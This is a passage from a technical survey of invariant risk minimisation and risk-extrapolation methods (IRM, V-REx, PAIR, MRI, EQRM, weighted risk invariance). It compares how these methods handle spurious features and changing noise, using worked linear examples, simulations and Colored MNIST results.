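Kamath and colleagues also give an example where exact IRM fails. Two inputs, X₁ and X₂, can each be −1, 0 or 1. In every domain, the expected value of Y is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. No invariant predictor can use both inputs, because their joint relation to Y changes between domains. X₁ has the same distribution everywhere, but X₂ is zero with probability ⅓ + 2θ, where θ depends on the domain and lies between −⅙ and ⅓.

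The predictor 0.3X₁ has a risk of 0.47 in every domain, and 0.3X₂ has a risk of 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in all the training domains, IRM selects 0.3X₂. As θ approaches ⅓, X₂ is almost always zero, and this predictor's risk approaches 0.5, which is no better than always predicting zero. The differences in risk are small, but IRM has selected the worse predictor for any domain where θ is positive. Requiring the whole distribution of Y given the chosen input to be the same in every domain would not help, because it already is for both inputs.

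Requiring equal risk would help here, because only 0.3X₁ of the two predictors has the same risk in every domain. IRM allows risk to differ between domains because the noise may change, but this example shows that a difference in risk can also indicate that a feature is less informative in some domains than in others. Kamath and colleagues warn against the strictest remedy, which would require the joint distribution of Y and the features to be the same in every domain, because this is impossible whenever the distribution of Y changes.

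Invariance across the training domains may also fail to extend to new ones. In another of their examples, a single parameter controls the two-bit model. Increasing it changes only the colour's link to the label until it reaches ¼, and only the shape's link after that. Training on every domain below ¼ would therefore suggest that the shape's link is stable. They prove that this cannot normally happen if the inputs and outcomes take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, which rules out such a switch at ¼. Almost any two domains are then enough to identify everything that exact IRM counts as invariant, but their general proof for the linear version requires a continuum of training domains.

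### Adding equal risks to IRMv1

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, combine the two kinds of invariance. Their objective, IRMX, has three parts: the average training risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty. In the two-bit model, the part of the risk that depends on b is

b·w₂(a·w₁ − 1),

so the risks are equal if w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1/a. The false IRMv1 solutions have w₁ = 1/(2a) and a non-zero w₂, so they fail this condition. Only the zero predictor and the causal predictor satisfy both conditions, and the causal one has the lower risk.

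Chen and colleagues prove this for squared and logistic loss, but only for predictors whose output changes sign when both inputs change sign. Without that restriction, a circle of predictors satisfies both conditions under squared loss. The causal predictor has the lowest risk on the circle, so the strict form of the combination still selects it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx alone would be enough in this example. They keep IRMv1 because the V-REx penalty becomes very weak when the training domains are similar. In their experiments on coloured digits, V-REx lost accuracy faster than IRMv1 as the colour's reliability became more similar in the two domains.

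The two-bit model also satisfies domain homoskedasticity automatically. Because Y is 1 or −1, its variance given X₁ is one minus the square of its conditional mean, so the noise cannot change while that mean stays fixed. X₁ also has the same distribution in every domain. For squared error in general, the proof requires E[Y²] and the distribution of the invariant features to be the same in every domain. With an invariant conditional mean, these conditions guarantee that the invariant predictor has equal risks across domains.

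Adding the V-REx condition removes false solutions of IRMv1, but it also excludes the causal predictor when the noise variance of Y changes between environments, a change that IRM tolerates. In the three-variable model, when only this variance changes, from 1 to 4, the causal predictor (risks 1 and 4) and the zero predictor (risks 2 and 5) are the only linear predictors that satisfy IRM's condition. Neither has equal risks, so no linear predictor satisfies both conditions. If the variance of X₁ is 6.25 instead of 1, the mixture X₂ − 0.2X₁ that misled IRM earlier satisfies both, and the combined method returns it instead of the causal predictor.

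Chen and colleagues recognise that noise between the invariant features and the label may make it impossible to meet the conditions exactly, so they allow both penalties to be slightly above zero. This accommodates small differences in noise, but in the three-variable example the variance of the causal predictor's risks is 2.25, which is too large for any small tolerance.

### Why the joint objective is hard to optimise

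With IRMv1 alone, no choice of penalty weight can recover the causal predictor in the two-bit example, because the false solution also has zero penalty and a lower training risk. In multi-objective optimisation, the causal predictor is called not *Pareto optimal* because another predictor is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Adding the V-REx penalty makes it Pareto optimal, but an algorithm still has to find it among many other Pareto optimal solutions.

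Three features of the objective make this difficult.

- The gradients of the penalties often conflict with the gradient of the training risk.
- Adding up the objectives with fixed weights can miss solutions where the set of best trade-offs is not convex, whatever the weights.
- The weights may need to be very large. In the training domains of the table, the false solution's risks differ by only 0.017, so the V-REx objective ranks the causal predictor above it only if β exceeds about 610.

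PAIR, the algorithm Chen and colleagues propose, first trains with ERM, then recalculates the weights at every step, aiming for a chosen ratio between the three objectives. By default, the target is an IRMv1 penalty 10¹⁰ times smaller than the training risk and a V-REx penalty 10¹² times smaller. Small batches make both penalties noisy, and the unbiased estimate of the IRMv1 penalty can be negative, which the solver does not accept. Chen and colleagues work around this by adding a constant or rescaling negative values, but concede that neither remedy is rigorous.

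One test of PAIR uses a regression problem in which Y = sin(X₁) + 1 and X₂ is spurious. With the two training domains drawn from different normal distributions, IRMv1, V-REx and the fixed-weight combination all failed to remove the dependence on X₂. PAIR removed it almost completely over the range of X₁ that the domains shared. Y contains no noise, so the causal predictor has zero risk in both domains. The result therefore supports the optimiser but does not test the combination under changing noise.

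### What finite data change

In a sample, correlations that are equal in the population differ slightly by chance. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit domains, where α = 0.25 and β is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Exact IRM and strict IRMv1 both find the causal predictor. Changing these probabilities by at most 0.005, to imitate sampling error, leaves strict IRMv1 with only the zero predictor. The change has little effect when the penalty weight is moderate, but as the weight grows the solution suddenly drops to zero. The penalty weight should therefore grow with the amount of data, but there is no theory of exactly how fast.

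V-REx has a similar problem. With 1,000 examples in each of the table's domains, the difference between the causal predictor's two measured risks has a standard deviation of about 0.02. This is larger than the false IRMv1 solution's true risk difference of 0.017, so V-REx needs a much larger sample to distinguish the two predictors reliably.

Whether IRM needs more data than ERM depends on the type of shift. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, derive sample sizes that are sufficient for each method to succeed with probability 1 − δ when choosing from a finite set of H models. For ERM to come within ν of the lowest possible training risk, a sufficient number of examples is

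(8L²/ν²)·log(2H/δ),

where L is a bound on the loss. Under pure covariate shift, where both methods aim for the same predictor, IRM's bound is the larger of two terms. One is almost identical to ERM's, and the other depends on how strictly IRM enforces its constraint but not on H. For a large set of models the two bounds are therefore nearly equal, and neither method has a clear advantage.

If the inputs include effects of Y, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM converges to the wrong predictor however much data it has. For linear and polynomial models with enough domains, IRM comes close to the right one with

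(16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2H/δ)

examples. Here L′ is a bound on the loss's derivative with respect to the scalar multiplier, and ε is the largest penalty that IRM tolerates. The distance from the right predictor shrinks only with the square root of ε, so halving it takes 16 times as much data under this bound. These figures are upper bounds on the data required, so they do not prove that one method needs more than the other.

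Ahuja and colleagues also assume that the variance of Y given the stable features is the same at every feature value and in every domain, and they use this to show that the target predictor has the lowest worst-case risk. This assumption is stronger than domain homoskedasticity, so their comparison does not cover cases where the noise changes.

### Conditioning on the label instead

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace IRMv1's failure to how IRM compares domains. Under squared error, IRM requires that in each domain the mean of Y, among inputs with prediction o, equals o. It never compares two domains directly. Their conditional means agree only because each must equal the same number. IRMv1 replaces this with one average per domain,

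E[oY] = E[o²],

and the right-hand side can now differ between domains. Nothing then forces the domains to agree. Requiring only that E[o² − oY] be equal across domains does not solve the problem. In a two-input example, Huh and Baidya find that this condition still allows a non-invariant predictor with a lower training risk than the invariant one.

Their alternative, MRI, reverses the conditioning by requiring the mean prediction for a given label to be the same in every domain. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that E[oY] be equal across domains. For linear predictors this condition is linear in the coefficients, so the problem is convex under squared error. In the two-bit model, E[oY] = a·w₁ + b·w₂, which is equal across domains only if w₂ = 0. MRI-v1 therefore finds the causal predictor without IRMv1's false solutions.

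Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature from a linear predictor if there are more domains than spurious features and the covariances of these features with Y vary in enough independent ways. Their model does not need normal noise or a binary label, unlike that of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but the requirement on the number of domains remains. In the earlier example with spurious means of 3 and 1, the sum of the two features also satisfies MRI-v1's condition.

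The approach also requires the label distribution to be the same in every domain. In the three-variable model, if only the variance of X₁ changes, from 1 to 4, the distribution of Y changes too. MRI-v1 then requires b₁ + b₂ = 0 and returns ½(X₂ − X₁), which has an average risk of 3, although the causal predictor has a risk of 1 in both domains. If only the noise in X₂ changes, the label distribution and the covariance of X₂ with Y both stay the same. MRI-v1's condition then rules out no predictors, so the method returns the same predictor as ERM, whereas V-REx and IRM both return the causal predictor.

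## Simulations with known causal coefficients

Simulations test the methods with limited data and imperfect optimisation. Because researchers write the equations themselves, they can still measure how far the learned coefficients are from the causal ones. Krueger and colleagues made the most direct comparison of IRM and V-REx by running both on a set of linear tasks.

### The eight linear tasks

Arjovsky and colleagues built the tasks by enlarging the three-variable model. X₁ becomes a block of ten causes of Y, and X₂ becomes a block of ten effects. A number e sets the size of some of the noise terms in each domain. There are three domains, with e = 0.2, 2 and 5, and 1,000 samples from each. Three yes-or-no choices give eight tasks:

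- The noise that changes with e is either the noise in Y or the noise in its effects.
- A hidden variable either influences the causes, Y and the effects, or is absent.
- The method receives either the original inputs or a mixture of them, produced by an orthogonal matrix.

The first error measure is the average squared difference between the learned and true coefficients on the causes. The second is the average squared coefficient on the effects, which should be zero. By these measures, IRM beat ERM and invariant causal prediction on all eight tasks, and on most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs, so its errors were large on the causes and small on the effects.

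The paper and its released code use the labels "homoskedastic" and "heteroskedastic" in opposite ways. In the paper's text, the variance of the noise in Y is e² in the "homoskedastic" tasks and fixed at 1 in the "heteroskedastic" ones. The code reverses this, which matches the ordinary meaning of the words. The results below follow the code, as do Krueger and colleagues. Krueger and colleagues' results support this reading, because V-REx fails on exactly the tasks where, according to the code, the noise in Y changes.

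### V-REx and IRM on the same tasks

Krueger and colleagues used the same settings but ran seven trials per task. Each cell in the table gives the error on the causes and then the error on the effects, except that cells for mixed inputs have only one number, as explained below. The last column shows an attempted repair of V-REx.

| Noise that changes | Hidden variable | Inputs | IRM | V-REx | V-REx minus variance of Y |
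|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the effects | No | Original | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.001, 0.008 | 0.82, 1.42 |
| In the effects | Yes | Original | 0.004, 0.006 | 0.004, 0.004 | 0.92, 1.11 |
| In the effects | No | Mixed | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.92 |
| In the effects | Yes | Mixed | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.94 |
| In Y | No | Original | 0.005, 0.10 | 0.039, 19.2 | 0.77, 1.04 |
| In Y | Yes | Original | 0.010, 0.10 | 0.078, 46.7 | 1.06, 0.99 |
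| In Y | No | Mixed | 0.039 | 7.8 | 0.86 |
| In Y | Yes | Mixed | 0.051 | 8.4 | 1.03 |

When the noise in the effects changes, both methods come within 0.01 of the causal coefficients. When the noise in Y changes, V-REx's error on the effects is roughly 190 times IRM's without the hidden variable and 470 times IRM's with it. V-REx's error varies a lot between trials (19.2 ± 3.3 and 46.7 ± 11.7), but by far less than the gap between the methods.

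For mixed inputs, the published table also lists an error of exactly zero on the effects for every method, even the failed repair. The code produces this zero because it classes an input as non-causal only if its true coefficient is exactly zero, and mixing leaves no true coefficient at zero. The "causal" error therefore covers all the coefficients, leaving none for the "non-causal" error. Since an orthogonal mixture preserves squared distances, the "causal" error is still a fair average over causes and effects.

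### Comparison with the exact solution

Without the hidden variable, the exact solutions are the same as in the three-variable model. Requiring equal risks gives the causal predictor if the noise in the effects changes, and the anti-causal one if the noise in Y changes. The strict form of IRM gives the causal predictor in both cases. The methods' failures in the simulations are therefore the ones expected from the algebra.

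If every weight in the equations were 1, the anti-causal predictor would have an error of 1 on the causes and 1 on the effects. V-REx's errors were 0.039 and 19.2, which might suggest that it weighted the causes correctly and only added some unwanted weight on the effects.

A more likely explanation is that the true coefficients were small. The paper describes the weights as Gaussian, and the code's Gaussian option divides them by the number of inputs. With the code's default of ten inputs (five causes and five effects), the true causal coefficients have an average square of 0.05. Setting them all to zero would therefore give an error of about 0.05 on the causes, close to V-REx's 0.039 and 0.078. The weights from Y to its effects would be small too, so reconstructing Y from an effect would take a large coefficient, which Krueger and colleagues show is 1 divided by the weight in the version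 with one cause and one effect. On this reading, V-REx ignored the causes almost completely. IRM recovered most of the causal relation, since its errors of 0.005 and 0.010 are well below 0.05.

IRM's error on the effects is still 0.10, whereas an exact solution would have an error of zero. One possible cause is the penalty weight, which Arjovsky and colleagues chose using the domain with e = 5. When the noise in Y changes across domains, that domain has the noisiest outcomes, and a predictor that uses the effects has a lower error there than the causal one. Choosing the weight by prediction error can then favour a penalty that is too weak.

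IRM's success also depends on the spread of the causes growing with e, as the noise in Y does. If the causes had kept a fixed variance of 25, with all weights equal to 1 and the noise in the effects fixed at 1, a mixture like the one in the three-variable model would have satisfied IRM's condition. Its risk would have been about 1.04 per cause-effect pair in every domain, compared with an average of 9.7 for the causal predictor, so strict IRM would have selected the mixture.

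### How much the hidden variable matters

Krueger and colleagues conclude that V-REx can handle hidden confounders, which are unobserved variables that influence both the inputs and Y, but the tasks are a mild test of this. At the code's default size, the weights on the hidden variable have a standard deviation of 0.1. Regressing Y on its causes while ignoring the hidden variable then gives the coefficients a mean squared bias of only about 0.002. Both methods had an error of 0.004 on the causes when the noise in the effects changed, so an uncorrected bias of this size would be hard to see in the results.

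These tasks show that a small violation of the equal-risk condition can be harmless. The hidden variable's spread grows with e, and its influence on Y acts as extra noise for any predictor that lacks it as an input. With the default weights, the causal predictor's risk rises from about 5 at e = 0.2 to about 11 at e = 5, even though the noise term of Y is fixed. V-REx still came close to the causal coefficients, because no other predictor had much more equal risks. Unequal causal risks mislead V-REx when the inputs include variables that can equalise the risks, such as effects of Y that predict it well.

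### Subtracting the variance of Y

If V-REx fails because some domains are noisier than others, an obvious fix is to subtract a measure of each domain's difficulty from its risk before comparing the risks. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting the variance of Y in each domain. This baseline comes from earlier work on worst-case training. Arjovsky and colleagues explain that using it there amounts to maximising the variance explained in the domain where it is smallest.

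The repair reduced the huge errors on the effects to about 1 but raised the errors on the causes to between 0.8 and 1.1. It also made V-REx fail on the four tasks that the plain version had solved.

The three-variable model shows why. The causal predictor's risk is s_Y, and the variance of Y is s₁ + s_Y, so the adjusted risk is

s_Y − (s₁ + s_Y) = −s₁.

The noise in Y cancels, but the variance explained by the cause remains. The adjusted risks are therefore equal only if the cause has the same spread in every domain, and in all eight tasks its spread changes with e.

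Suppose s₁ = e². If the noise in the effect changes across domains (s₂ = e² and s_Y = 1), the causal predictor's adjusted risks are −0.04, −4 and −25. The anti-causal predictor (0, 1) has a risk of e², so its adjusted risk is −1 in every domain, and the repaired method picks it. If the noise in Y changes instead (s_Y = e² and s₂ = 1), the best predictors with equal adjusted risks are (0, 0), which always outputs zero, and (2, 0), which doubles the causal prediction. Neither explains any of the variance of Y.

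Both of these predictors ignore the effects, so the condition alone does not explain the errors of about 1 on the effects in this second group of tasks. Poor optimisation probably contributed.

Subtracting the variance of Y does work when only the noise in Y changes. With s₁ and s₂ fixed, the adjusted risks are equal only if the weight on X₂ is 0 or 2, and the causal predictor has the lower risk. This holds even at s₁ = 6.25, where IRM returns a mixture of cause and effect. The adjustment therefore replaces the assumption that the noise is constant with an assumption that the spread of the causes is constant, which is hard to defend if the domains come from interventions on the inputs.

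IRMv1 needs no such baseline, because subtracting a constant from a domain's risk does not change the derivative in its penalty.

### Subtracting the best achievable risk

Another candidate baseline is the lowest risk that any predictor could reach in the domain. The difference between a predictor's risk and this minimum is its *regret*. In the three-variable model the lowest risk is s_Y·s₂/(s_Y + s₂), so the causal predictor's regret is

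s_Y − s_Y·s₂/(s_Y + s₂) = s_Y²/(s_Y + s₂).

This depends on both noise variances. In the table, s₁ is fixed and every variance not mentioned is 1.

| Change between domains | Regret of the causal predictor | Best predictor with equal regret |
|---|---|---|
| s_Y goes from 1 to 4 | 0.5 and 3.2 | (0.32, 0.68) |
| s₂ goes from 1 to 4 | 0.5 and 0.2 | (0.68, 0.32) |

Equalising regret does not recover the cause in either row, although plain V-REx does in the second. The best predictor in a domain uses both the cause and the effect, so the causal predictor has larger regret in domains where the effect is more informative.

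A method that limits regret aims instead to stay close to the best available predictor in every domain. Both predictors in the last column have a regret of only 0.07 in each of their two domains. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a suitable baseline stops noisy domains from dominating worst-case training, and regret does this well. Finding the causes would require subtracting s_Y itself, which means knowing the causal predictor's risk in advance.

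### EQRM with a thousand domains

Eastwood and colleagues simulated the three-variable model with 1,000 domains and 200,000 samples in each. They fixed s₁ at 1 and s_Y at 2, and drew the standard deviation of the noise in X₂ for each domain from a log-normal distribution with parameters 0 and 0.5. X₂ therefore predicts Y better than X₁ does in a typical domain, but its relationship with Y varies between domains.

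As α approached 1, EQRM's coefficients approached the causal ones, and its risks across domains clustered around the causal predictor's risk of 2. α also worked as intended, since the predictor trained for each quantile of the risk distribution had the lowest risk at that quantile. Quantile estimates became less accurate with fewer domains.

The speed of the approach follows from the risk formula. If a predictor's weights sum to 1 and its weight on X₂ is b₂, its risk is 2(1 − b₂)² + b₂²·s₂. This risk grows with s₂, so its α-quantile is its value at q, the α-quantile of s₂. The weight on X₂ that minimises this quantile is 2/(2 + q). Setting the standard deviation of the logarithm to 0.5 gives these values.

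| α | Weight on the cause | Weight on the effect | α-quantile of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.83 |

The predictor for α = 0.99 still gives some weight to the effect, and does worse than the causal predictor in only about one domain in 1,000. Someone who wants good predictions in domains drawn from this distribution would therefore benefit from using the causal predictor instead only in very rare cases.

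If s₂ had an upper limit D, minimising the true quantile would always leave a weight of at least 2/(2 + D) on the effect. EQRM would still reach the causal predictor as α approached 1, because its smoothed estimate of the risk distribution extends beyond the highest possible risk.

The simulation keeps the noise in Y fixed, so the equal-risk condition holds by design. If s_Y varied without limit instead of s₂, EQRM would become fully anti-causal as α approached 1.

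### When the training domains are similar

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) simulates domains that differ only slightly, using five causes and five effects of Y. Y is the sum of the causes plus noise of variance 1, and each effect is Y plus its own noise. Each cause, and the noise in each effect, has variance e². One of the two training domains has e = 0.2, and the other has a larger e.

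They also propose two variants of IRMv1, mm-IRMv1 and v-IRMv1. Both square the derivative for each example before averaging, which makes the penalty linear in the data distribution, and then extrapolate the penalties across domains as REx does with risks. mm-IRMv1 follows MM-REx, and v-IRMv1 follows V-REx. The table lists the error on the causes first, then the error on the effects.

| Values of e | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
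|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49, 0.21 | 0.41, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42, 0.69 | 1.15, 0.58 | 1.01, 0.56 |

All three methods get worse as the domains become more alike, and mm-IRMv1 has the smallest errors throughout. The first row is uncertain because IRMv1's error of 0.49 on the causes has a spread of 0.84.

Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the decline to the weakness of the IRMv1 penalty when domains are similar. Their equations point to a further problem, which is that a mixture of causes and effects can also satisfy IRM's condition. The sum of the causes has variance 5e², and the average of the five effects measures Y with error variance e²/5. The ratio is 25 in every domain, well above the ratio of four at which such a mixture becomes possible in the three-variable model. Here the mixture is the average effect minus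 about 0.04 times the sum of the causes.

The mixture's risk is 0.21e², while the causal predictor's is 1. Averaged over the two domains, the mixture's risk is 0.42, 0.11 and 0.04 in the three rows, so strict IRM would choose it every time. More domains of this kind would not help, because the mixture satisfies the condition for every e. An equal-risk rule would reject the mixture, whose risk changes with e, and find the causes, because the noise in Y is fixed. However, the mixture's error on the effects would be only 0.04, much less than the error reported for IRMv1, so the trained models had not converged to it.

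The new penalties are also less tolerant of noise than IRM's, because they square the derivative for each example and random errors no longer cancel. For the causal predictor in this simulation, the average squared derivative is 20e² times the variance of the noise in Y, or 0.8 at e = 0.2 and 80 at e = 2, whereas the original IRMv1 penalty is zero in both domains. If the noise in Y differed between domains, the new penalties would differ too, even for the causal predictor.

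Jin (2024) argues that noise can send both IRMv1 and V-REx in the wrong direction during optimisation, and proposes ICorr, which looks for a representation whose correlation with the outcome is the same in every domain. Whether changing noise in Y affects such a rule depends on the measure of association it uses. In the three-variable model, the covariance of X₁ and Y is s₁, which does not depend on that noise, but their correlation coefficient is the square root of s₁/(s₁ + s_Y), which falls as the noise rises.

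## Coloured-digit experiments

In the linear simulations, the inputs were either meaningful variables or linear mixtures of them. Coloured-digit tasks test whether the same conditions can guide a neural network that must learn its own features from images. Researchers add the misleading feature themselves, so they still know which feature the network should use.

### The design of Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built the first such task, Colored MNIST, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made each example in three steps.

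1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 25% to get the final label Y.
3. Colour the digit red or green. The colour matches Y in 80% of cases in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

Shape is therefore a cause of the label, and colour is an effect of it. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. Colour is more accurate in training, so the best rule on the pooled training data always follows colour. That rule is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test domain. A network trained with ERM scored 87.4% and 17.1%. Its training accuracy is above 85%, so it must also have memorised some of the noisy labels.

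Both families of methods should reject colour. A rule based on colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain and 10% in the other, so its risks are unequal. The probability of a label given the colour also differs between the domains, so colour fails the invariant-function condition too. Shape meets both conditions because the label-flip rate and the mix of digits are the same in every domain. The task can therefore show whether the penalties work in a neural network, but not which condition is better.

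### Similar scores for V-REx and IRM

The table gives accuracy in the test domain, in percent. The second row covers methods that minimise the highest training risk.

| Method | Krueger and colleagues | Eastwood and colleagues, after ERM pretraining | Eastwood and colleagues, from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Worst-case training | 22.3 | 29.0 | 27.3 |
| IRM | 66.9 | 69.7 | 52.5 |
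| V-REx | 68.7 | 71.6 | 55.2 |
| EQRM | – | 71.4 | 53.4 |

A network trained on uncoloured images, which cannot use colour, scored 73.0% in the first set of experiments and 72.1% in the second. After pretraining, V-REx scores about two points higher than IRM, a small difference compared with the gap of more than 40 points between IRM and ERM. The timing of the penalty matters much more than the choice between the two methods, since each scores about 17 points lower when started from random weights.

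These scores depend on settings that researchers tuned on the test domain, so they show that good settings exist but not that a user could find them without test data. Krueger and colleagues reused the settings from the original IRM experiment, replacing only the penalty, and mark their results as tuned on the test set. Eastwood and colleagues also used test-domain data, which they say is hard to avoid on Colored MNIST. Krueger and colleagues also report a comparison in which settings were chosen using held-out training-domain data and each domain served as the test domain in turn. ERM, IRM and V-REx all averaged about 52% in that comparison.

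Even the successful networks were not fully invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the probability of the label against the network's output in each domain. The curves for IRM were closer together than those for ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs, where examples were few. Arjovsky and colleagues also note that a method that matches the distribution of features given the label could solve this task equally well, because the digits and labels have the same distribution in every domain. Such a method would fail if the mix of digits changed.

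### Adding covariate shift

Krueger and colleagues changed the mix of inputs in three variants of the task, keeping the unstable link between colour and label.

- **Class imbalance:** the share of the digits 0 to 4 differs between the training domains.
- **Digit imbalance:** the share of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7 differs. The digits 0 and 5 are left out.
- **Colour imbalance:** there are two shades of red and two of green, and the share of each shade differs.

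The parameter p sets the size of the shift. At p = 0.5 there is no imbalance, and at p = 0 the training domains share no kinds of input. Averaged over three runs with the original IRM settings, V-REx did better than IRM in all three variants.

To check whether the settings were to blame, they also tried 340 random combinations at each value of p. When p was small, no combination brought IRM above chance. V-REx beat chance in 4.4% of combinations for class imbalance and 23.7% for digit imbalance (both at p = 0.1), and in 2.0% for colour imbalance (at p = 0.2). At higher values of p, more combinations worked for IRM than for V-REx, because V-REx more often learned a degenerate rule such as "not colour". They did not count this rule as a success because it scores 90% in the test domain only because the link between colour and label reverses there.

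The design suggests why IRM has trouble at small p. In the digit variant, suppose digits 1, 2, 6 and 7 make up a share p of one training domain and 1 − p of the other. At p = 0, every digit identifies the domain it came from. A network can then rely heavily on colour for digits from the 90% domain and less on it for the others. Since no digit occurs in both domains, this predictor is optimal in each, so it satisfies IRM's constraint even though it uses colour. V-REx penalises it because colour is more reliable in one domain than in the other, which makes the risks differ.

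The table shows the same effect at other values of p. It gives each method's penalty, before weighting, for the predictor with the lowest squared error on the pooled data, with labels coded as −1 and 1.

| p | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0144 | 0.0105 |
| 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.0106 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0106 |

At p = 0.1 the IRMv1 penalty is about a seventh of its value without the shift, while the V-REx penalty has hardly changed. Krueger and colleagues attribute their result to V-REx's general robustness to covariate shift. The calculation suggests a more specific reason, that the shift hides the violation IRM needs to detect. The networks used cross-entropy instead of squared error, so their exact figures would differ.

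### Adding noise that depends on the digit

Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, also moved digits between domains, but they first gave some digits noisier labels than others. The label flips with probability 5% for the digits 0, 1, 5 and 6, and 25% for the rest. The noise is therefore heteroskedastic across inputs, but each digit has the same flip rate in every domain.

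They made a second version with covariate shift. It places 65% of the low-noise digits in the first training domain, 5% in the second and 30% in the test domain, then fills the domains with the other digits so that all three are the same size. If all ten digits are equally common, low-noise digits make up 78% of the first domain and 6% of the second. An ideal shape classifier is then wrong 9% of the time in the first domain and 24% in the second, so the correct predictor violates the equal-risk condition.

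To measure the penalties directly, Wong and colleagues replaced each image with two numbers, one for the digit and one for the colour. The table gives the V-REx penalty in thousandths.

| Version | Predictor based on the digit | Predictor based on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of digits everywhere | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| Digits shifted between domains | 1.1 | 0.4 |

V-REx prefers the digit in the first version and colour in the second. The reversal depends on both changes in the table, because the digit's new penalty of 1.1 is still lower than colour's original 5.4. The shift therefore also brought the colour predictor's risks closer together. This would not happen with a rule that is wrong 20% and 10% of the time whatever the digit, so the size of the effect depends on details of the construction.

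On the images themselves, the test accuracies in percent, with standard errors over five runs, were as follows.

| Method | Same mix of digits | Digits shifted |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 ± 2.3 | 51.1 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 67.2 ± 2.7 | 61.3 ± 4.7 |
| V-REx | 67.4 ± 2.3 | 58.2 ± 2.3 |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1 ± 2.9 | 74.7 ± 3.8 |

The settings again came from test-domain data. V-REx lost 9 points when the digits shifted, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. IRM lost 6 points, only slightly more than one standard error, and its lead over V-REx in the shifted version is also too small to distinguish from noise. These runs therefore support the conclusion that the shift harms V-REx, but they do not establish that IRM handles it better.

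### How the two findings fit together

Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx does well under covariate shift, but Wong and colleagues found that it does badly. Their results differ because of the label noise. Moving digits between domains does not change the risk of an ideal shape predictor if every digit has the same flip rate, but it makes one domain harder than another if the flip rate depends on the digit.

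| Label noise | Same mix of digits in each domain | Different mix in each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every digit | Shape has equal risks; V-REx and IRM score alike | Shape has equal risks; V-REx does better |
| Depends on the digit | Shape has equal risks; V-REx and IRM score alike | Shape has unequal risks; V-REx loses accuracy |

V-REx's condition fails only when both changes occur together. In all four cases, the probability of the label given the digit is the same in every domain, so a predictor based on shape always satisfies IRM's condition. IRM therefore has the right target here, and its failures come from a weak penalty or limited data.

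### Weighted risk invariance

Wong and colleagues repair the equal-risk condition by comparing risks on a common mix of inputs. Let Z be the stable features of the input and p_e(z) their density in domain e, which measures how common each value is there. For domains i and j, the weighted risk is

R_ij(f) = E_i[p_j(Z) · ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where the expectation runs over domain i. Each example in domain i therefore counts in proportion to how common its stable features are in domain j, and vice versa. The method minimises the sum of the ordinary risks plus

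λ · (sum over pairs of domains of (R_ij(f) − R_ji(f))²).

If f uses only Z, and the distribution of Y given Z is the same everywhere, the expected loss at z is some function L(z) that does not depend on the domain. Then

R_ij(f) = ∫ p_i(z) · p_j(z) · L(z) dz.

Swapping i and j leaves the product of the densities unchanged, so the two weighted risks are equal, however noisy Y is at each value of z.

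In the shifted digit task, the low-noise digits have shares of 78% and 6%. With digits grouped by flip rate, the weighted error of the shape classifier is

0.78 × 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.22 × 0.94 × 0.25 = 0.054

in both training domains. A colour rule that is wrong 20% of the time in one domain and 10% in the other has weighted errors of 0.051 and 0.025, so the penalty still rejects it.

V-REx is the special case in which every example has the same weight. Another option is importance weighting, which multiplies the losses in one domain by p_j/p_i. This ratio becomes very large for inputs that are rare in domain i and is undefined for inputs that never occur there. Weighting by the density avoids both problems. Examples from regions that the domains do not share have zero weight, so only the ordinary risk term applies to them.

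Equal weighted risks do not always imply that a predictor ignores unstable features. For example, if all the weights are zero, every predictor has equal weighted risks. Wong and colleagues prove the implication for a linear model in which Y is a linear function of Z plus normal noise of fixed variance. Each unstable feature is a multiple of Y plus noise, and the multiple and the noise can both vary between domains. Expanding the squared errors shows that the weighting cancels the terms that involve only Z and Y, and that the remaining terms all contain the coefficients on the unstable features. These coefficients must be zero if there are more domains than unstable features and a general-position condition holds. That condition requires more than twice as many pairs of domains as unstable features, so even one unstable feature requires at least three domains.

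General position provably holds with probability one for weights based on density ratios, and is conjectured to hold for other weights. The noise in this model has the same variance at every input, so the causal predictor already has equal unweighted risks. The theorem therefore does not cover the heteroskedastic noise that motivated the method.

Weighting also cannot correct for noise that differs between domains at the same input. In the three-variable model, if only the noise in Y changes, X₁ has the same density in both domains, so the weights are the same. The noisier domain still has a higher weighted risk unless the predictor has a coefficient of 1 on X₂. The method therefore selects the anti-causal predictor, as V-REx does.

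### Gaussian simulations

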